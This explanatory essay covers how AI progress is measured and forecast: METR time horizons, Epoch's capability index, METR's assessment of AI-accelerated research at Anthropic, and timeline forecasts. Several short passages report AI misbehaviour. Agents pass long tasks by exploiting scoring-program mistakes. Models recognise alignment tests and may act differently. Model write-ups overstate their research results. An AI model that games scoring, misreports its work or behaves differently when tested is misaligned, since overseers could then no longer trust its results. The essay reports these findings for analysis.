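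METR replaced its chart again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on public models. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

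The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time does not change. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, in which case it has underestimated the length of those tasks and therefore the growth rate.

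However, the same multiple of human time can represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved past 30 minutes between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60. Some of the rapid growth in those years may have come from how little difficulty rises below 30 minutes.

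Observers also disagree about reliability. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 article, put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year. In a discussion of the article, a commenter argued that the 80% horizon had returned to a slower pace after OpenAI's o3 model. If so, the length of tasks that models could sometimes complete was growing faster than the length they could complete reliably. The article predicted that the 50% trend would slow too, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The 3.6-month figure from November does not show a slowdown yet.

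### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links tests

Epoch's index uses a curve of the same shape but does without human times. Ho and colleagues introduced the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all of them.

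Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two. In the invented example below, α is 1 and the old test's difficulty is 0.

| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | not run | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Late | not run | 73% | 5 |

The middle model's 88% on the old test puts its ability at 2. It scored only 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 2 units above the model's ability, at 4. The late model's 73% on the new test puts its ability 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5. The early and late models have never taken the same test, but the formula puts them on one scale.

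The link is only as reliable as the scores of the models in the middle. Suppose the middle model's developer had trained it on similar questions and it scored 27% on the new test. The new test would then appear to have a difficulty of 3, and the late model's estimated ability would drop to 4 even though its own score had not changed. Saturated tests are also unreliable, because small differences in score near the top correspond to large differences in ability. A rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of ability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7. A few faulty questions can therefore change the estimate a lot, so an index constantly needs new, hard benchmarks.

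According to Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human time, but this makes its units harder to interpret. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user can't tell from a two-point lead which tasks Astra can do that Fable cannot. The overall scores can also be misleading, because on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164.

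### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic's version of the index draws partly on internal benchmarks. Its scores followed a nearly straight line for years, then rose from about 153 to about 161 in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026).

Anthropic fitted lines whose slope could change at a chosen model. Growth accelerated from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Extended for a year, the old and new slopes from the second fit give forecasts 52 points apart, more than twice the difference between GPT-4o and o3 on the same index.

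The steep slope depends heavily on one release date. At the old rate, a gain of eight points takes about six months, so the same model with the same score would have been on the old trend line if Anthropic had announced it in August.

The jump could have several explanations, each with different consequences. Anthropic may have found better methods that will keep producing faster gains. The company said that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. The jump may also be due to model size, since Mythos Preview appears to belong to a larger class of model than Opus. In that case, the jump would be a single step, and growth could then return to the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored on the old trend, which is consistent with this explanation.

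Or Anthropic may have tuned the model, perhaps unintentionally, to the kinds of tasks in its internal benchmarks. This would raise Anthropic's version of the index more than Epoch's. The result for Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic had the same opportunity to tune that model.

Models from later in the year suggest both a jump and a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. dprkay thinks METR makes a good case against a jump alone, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the points well.

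### An audit of the public record

Forecasting a date from such measurements requires combining results from different tests, versions and companies. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether the public record supports this. Fabricio Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones but found he could not without strong assumptions. His audit covers 62 systems (27 closed and 35 with weights that anyone can download), 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events up to August 12, 2026.

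Very few systems have both a compute estimate and a measure of ability, which are needed to relate the two. Costa found compute estimates for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven had both. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026, and none of the open-weight systems had a horizon. The missing horizons probably stem from his use of Time Horizon 1.1, since METR had measured open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking on the older tasks. The missing compute figures are harder to obtain because companies choose not to publish them.

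The record also changes scale when a new version of a test replaces an old one. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its task sets. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That difference alone would shorten a 165-day doubling time to 137 days, close to the 131 days METR found. He also compared MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The relation looked like a simple shift or a large change of scale, depending on the mathematical form he chose. With only six or seven models in common, he could reliably detect distortions of about 25%, but detecting one of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 models.

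METR's Time Horizon 1.1 program supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the audit had the equivalent of fewer than two equally represented sources. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results, so their agreement with each other is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Costa selected the systems himself, and a different selection would change the percentages. He also used only public evidence, so the audit shows how little outsiders can establish about the relation between compute and ability. AI companies have far more complete records of their own models and could know much more. Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible, but he wants forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier versions, and how much computation the model could use.

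### Why a score can differ from ability

Test questions and answers can leak into training data, so a model may recall an answer that it could not work out. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 40% lower on private tasks, but most of the evidence is against leakage as the cause. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public tasks that ask the agent to optimize an AI system. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this type. METR suspects that the estimate dropped because it is sensitive to a few tasks.

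An agent can also pass without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR has people check suspicious runs, but this becomes harder as tasks get longer.

Other problems make scores too low. A tester may give the model poor tools, stop it too early, or fail to find the instructions that work best. METR changed the software it uses to run agents and retested five models on the same tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, and METR found that both models had scored significantly better in the old setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes, though this could be chance. METR now adjusts its setup for each new model on a small separate set of tasks before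 the main test, but it cannot rule out that a better setup exists.

Some models can tell when they are being tested. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, from tests of capability. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently than in ordinary use. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not remove any error caused by that difference.

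Public results also omit many models. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. A copy from September lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and the chart covers only public models. Companies use stronger models internally before releasing them, so the best score on a public chart is a lower limit on what existing models can do.

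### From clean tasks to real work

Automatic scoring requires tasks with clear answers, and much real work doesn't have them. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, asks agents to fix problems in real software projects and runs tests on the result. METR found in March 2026 that the people who maintain those projects would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Code can work and still be badly written or make later changes harder.

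METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same update put the time horizon at about a work week, so a model can complete a week-long programming task and still be poor at deciding what is worth testing.

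In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the difference is enormous. Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models in September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

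Part of this gap comes from the conversion, since 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Staff may also give AI requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam addresses. But even METR's three-hour estimate for Mythos Preview at an 80% success rate is 15 times as long as 12 minutes. The data support Naam's view that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how much office work a person can hand over without checking it.

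The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work than most benchmarks because it uses paid freelance projects and human judges. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% only 13 months later. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, despite its high score on Epoch's index.

This rapid rise matters because automatic scoring and artificially tidy tasks can't explain it. But it doesn't mean that ability grew sixteenfold. In the formula behind Epoch's index, with α set to 1, going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes a gain of 3.3 units of ability. Another gain of that size would raise the score to about 95%, leaving the Remote Labor Index close to saturation too.

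## How AI research done by AI could change the pace

Forecasters who extend a trend in test scores assume that the research behind it will continue at a similar pace. AI companies now have their own models do much of this research, so each better model could help them build the next one sooner. If this made AI progress faster and faster, the result would be an intelligence explosion. That would happen only if the extra research done by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

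### The feedback equation

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S means getting the same results from half the computation. A simple equation for its growth is:

growth rate of S = k × L^a × S^(−b)

L is the amount of research labor and k is a constant. The exponent a sets how strongly progress responds to more labor, and b sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless labor increases.

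Companies used to make up for this by hiring. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains that growth in staff and computing power together kept the rate of progress roughly steady. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, described below.

Once AI supplies the labor, L grows with S. If the two grow in proportion, L^a is proportional to S^a, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(a − b). Progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller.

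If b is 1 and a is 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If a is 0.7 with the same b, the growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.3), and each doubling takes about 23% more time than the one before. The table shows what happens in each case if the first doubling takes six months.

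| a (with b = 1) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. With a = 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 46 months. Software can't improve infinitely, so a shortage of chips or some other limit would stop the process first. The equation can show whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not when it will stop.

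In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of this feedback for METR, including whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. A speedup would not be enough evidence that it is, because research labor rises quickly while AI is taking over work from people, whatever the values of a and b. If a is smaller than b, progress could accelerate for a year or two during the handover and then slow down.

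### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

Ten times the labor makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same, but ten times as fast if computing power also grows tenfold.

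This bottleneck can reverse the result of the feedback equation. Suppose a = 1.2 applies to labor and compute combined, and the company can't get any more chips. The exponent on labor alone is then 1.2 × 0.55, or 0.66, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(−0.34). Each doubling takes 27% longer than the last instead of 13% less time, even though the AI's research ability hasn't changed.

Greenblatt's formula may understate this limit, because it assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. That is impossible if an idea works only at large scale and nobody has enough chips to test it there. Or the formula may overstate the limit, because better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each one.

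### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about this feedback inside a company comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, METR sent evaluators into the company, whose combined hours matched those of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

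METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is the growth of Anthropic's version of the capability index since October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
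| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made progress in one year that would previously have taken almost two. The figure across all developers is 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

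Data from the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Someone who saw only the released models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

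Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

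METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

Anthropic gave a slightly lower estimate in a public report in August, describing AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

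The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

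### Another explanation for the acceleration

Anthropic's acceleration may have come from reasoning training rather than from AI assistance, as nostalgebraist suspects. Coding agents were still too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's similar speedup. If reasoning training and AI assistance had each doubled Anthropic's pace, its progress should have accelerated twice, but the public index shows only one speedup for each company.

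Epoch AI found that a new training method can have an effect this large. On three measures of capability, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and made progress two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration.

This explanation is partly compatible with METR's. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could be sustaining it now. The index can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how fast capabilities grow. The evidence that led METR to credit AI is mostly redacted, so for now outsiders can either rely on METR's judgment or keep both explanations open.

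### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, with a factor of four from training compute and a factor of six from algorithms. Doubling the pace means growing 24 × 24, or 576-fold, a year. If training compute still supplies a factor of four, algorithms must supply a factor of 144. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms have to improve about 2.8 times as fast as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times for this step, but then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

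Better algorithms depend on both research labor and experiments. If the two are equally important, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the labor input has to rise by the square of the speedup, so making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required labor keeps rising. Cotra estimates it at about ten times today's level.

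She compares this to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Such a researcher would be far more valuable than a team of ten, whose members get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results. The estimate is very uncertain but close to the roughly 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally reported in October.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

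The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group's computer model simulates how automation, starting with coding, changes the pace of progress. An important milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. They also found a new way to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, meaning a system good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They estimated how many times faster AI made engineers, subtracted one to get the extra speed, and assumed that this extra speed would keep doubling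 at regular intervals.

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI doubled the speed of coding, that the extra speed (the amount added to the speed without AI) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple calculation gave a date of May 2028 for the automated coder. With other methods also considered, the median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

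METR's assessment then led to a major revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the assessment implied AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate is an extra 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace from 1 to about 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The new estimate put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

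The group changed its forecast partly by filtering the many possible histories that the model produces. Each history is based on different assumptions about things like how well AI chooses research projects. The forecasters kept the histories that matched the speedup inferred from METR and looked at what happened next in them. They also extended several trends by simpler methods.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
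|---|---|
| Model filtered for a 1.7-times speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported speedups | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Forecasts made earlier in the year were for much later dates. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler version of the group's model with eight parameters, which predicted 99% automation of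 AI research and development in about 2032.

A large revision is reasonable after an event that was so unlikely under the model, but the event also casts doubt on the model. Filtering keeps only the unusual histories that match the new evidence. If the model is wrong about how AI research works, those histories may match the November speedup but still give the wrong dates for later events. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible mistakes but could not firmly conclude which had caused the error. When they also required the histories to match a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

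The five methods agree fairly closely, but they share much of their evidence. Most depend on data about Anthropic, and the starting figure of 1.7 falls to 1.4 when all developers are included. If AI still caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its effect would be about 1.3 times, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for the year.

### Who or what gets the credit

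Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, then became less comfortable with them. His main argument about the cause of the acceleration, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), concerns computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI.

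Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did expand its experiments, because computing power for testing ideas becomes more useful when AI lets researchers produce more of them. In a follow-up post, he estimates the effect by assuming that Anthropic increased labor and experimental compute in the same proportion. Labor then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, matching the exponents in Greenblatt's formula. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labor and 36% to experimental compute. With growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI labor alone would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

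Tadepalli's calculation depends on the price of extra chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the follow-up, explains that he assumed each additional unit of compute costs the same, and conceded that this is probably false. A company that has to buy scarce chips or take them away from its customers will expand its experiments less, so AI labor would account for more of the acceleration. By his figures, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling.

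METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then it would have made neither gain without AI, and METR could be right to credit AI with both. But a forecaster needs to separate the two gains, because a company can copy AI researchers much more easily than it can obtain chips. The larger the share of the gains that came from chips, the more a chip shortage would slow the next round of progress. Tadepalli also thinks regulators have more reason to restrict research compute if it is responsible for much of the acceleration.

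Google DeepMind's recent progress gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Six months earlier, Google's public models had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November the gap had nearly closed. He finds this hard to explain if the best internal models now drive progress, since a company with weaker ones should fall further behind. He acknowledges that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

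### What staff report and what they would trade

The 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff clicked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but both Cotra and Tadepalli had used them to show that AI could account for the acceleration.

Tadepalli now thinks even a sevenfold speedup is implausible. It would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up its best AI models. In Greenblatt's formula, seven times the labor makes software progress about 2.9 times as fast, and cutting compute by 91% slows it to about a third of its original rate, so the two cancel out. By similar reasoning, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up those models. Tadepalli suspects that few of the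 researchers would agree with either statement.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Both answers imply that the newer AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only a little larger.

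The OpenAI question usefully makes people weigh AI against something they value. A speedup multiple is also easier to exaggerate after one impressive day than an answer to that question. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full week without AI. He might have been tempted to report a fivefold speedup, although that figure applied only to the review.

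However, the survey compares new AI with slightly older AI rather than with no AI, so the factor of 1.3 leaves out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2. The survey also covers a different company, whose models and working methods may have helped its researchers less. The survey is therefore a good reason to distrust the figure of 12 times, but weaker evidence that AI's total effect at Anthropic is small.

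An earlier experiment gives another reason to be cautious about self-reports. In early 2025, METR (2025) asked experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without them. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

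METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who refused probably included the people who gained most from AI, which would make the measured benefit too small. The follow-up found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which Kokotajlo treated as close to a lower bound.

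Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic found that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) still argues that it implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as fast. His result requires the new code to be as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If he is right, the speedup was already well above 1.3 by mid-2026, though still far below 12.

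Even inflated self-reports can be useful for measuring a trend. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported coding speedup rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed grew from 0.25 to 3. If staff exaggerated the extra speed by the same proportion each time, it still grew twelvefold. Lifland and colleagues relied on this argument in August. The argument fails if people became more enthusiastic as the models improved, or if the survey changed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked Anthropic for basic details, including the exact question and how long staff had spent answering it.

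### How well AI does research by itself

Direct tests show that AI is still much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their scores are weaker evidence of invention because those models had already been exposed to the human method.

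Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents worked on two research questions before the human researchers had published their answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

These are only a few projects, and AI companies have stronger internal models and larger budgets. But METR's findings at Anthropic are similar. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

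AI can speed up research considerably even while people choose the projects. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

A company can gain only so much this way. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it a hundred times faster, the researcher finishes a project only about twice as fast. To finish ten times as fast, the researcher would have to hand over at least 90% of the work. Fast coding also lets people try many more ideas, which could raise the gain, but only if they have the computing power to test them. The weak results on independent research therefore make a tenfold speedup harder to believe, and they give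 some support to Tadepalli's view that extra experiments accounted for much of the gain.

The results mean that research labor in the feedback equation does not yet grow in proportion to software quality, because people still judge which experiments are worth running, and their number grows slowly. If AI acquires that judgment, the feedback could become much stronger within one generation of models. The AI Futures Project follows research judgment closely for this reason.

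### From AI research to other expert work

A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be better than people at medicine, law or running a company. In the AI Futures Project's model, broader expertise is a further milestone that AI will reach through faster AI research. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence about this step. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often agree that AI may automate AI research, but think AI will then have to wait for data from other fields.

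The feedback works best where a company can quickly test an improvement on its own computers. Testing a new training method can take only days, whereas testing a medical treatment may take years, and a business decision may never have a clear right answer. More AI researchers would not directly shorten those delays. They might find methods that learn from much less data, as people do. But the acceleration at Anthropic is not evidence that they would, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

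The forecasts for the two milestones therefore need separate evidence. METR's assessment is a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, even if AI's share of the acceleration is well below 80%. The 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 also depends on how quickly research skill carries over to work that is slow or hard to check.

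## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, though not yet those for 2027. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and in mathematics. Predictions about jobs and daily life have been more accurate, except for some bold ones that came true late or not at all.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same group of people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts, who include much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, people whose predictions were unusually accurate in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The median expert spent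 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

For numerical questions, panelists give a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. On many questions they also give a 25th and a 75th percentile. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030 and saw a 75% chance of at least 9%. The organizers write down in advance how they will decide each outcome. They weight the experts' answers by age, experience, employer and other traits, in case people with certain views were more willing to join.

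The organizers reward accuracy using proper scoring rules, under which people do best by stating what they believe. The Brier score, the best-known rule for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

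*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average panelist) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
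| 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (medians of the three groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Only 23% of the experts on the panel expected AI to score 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030. AI passed 90% about four years before that date.

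The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports panelists' forecasts of AI time horizons, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that already exceeded the public's forecast.

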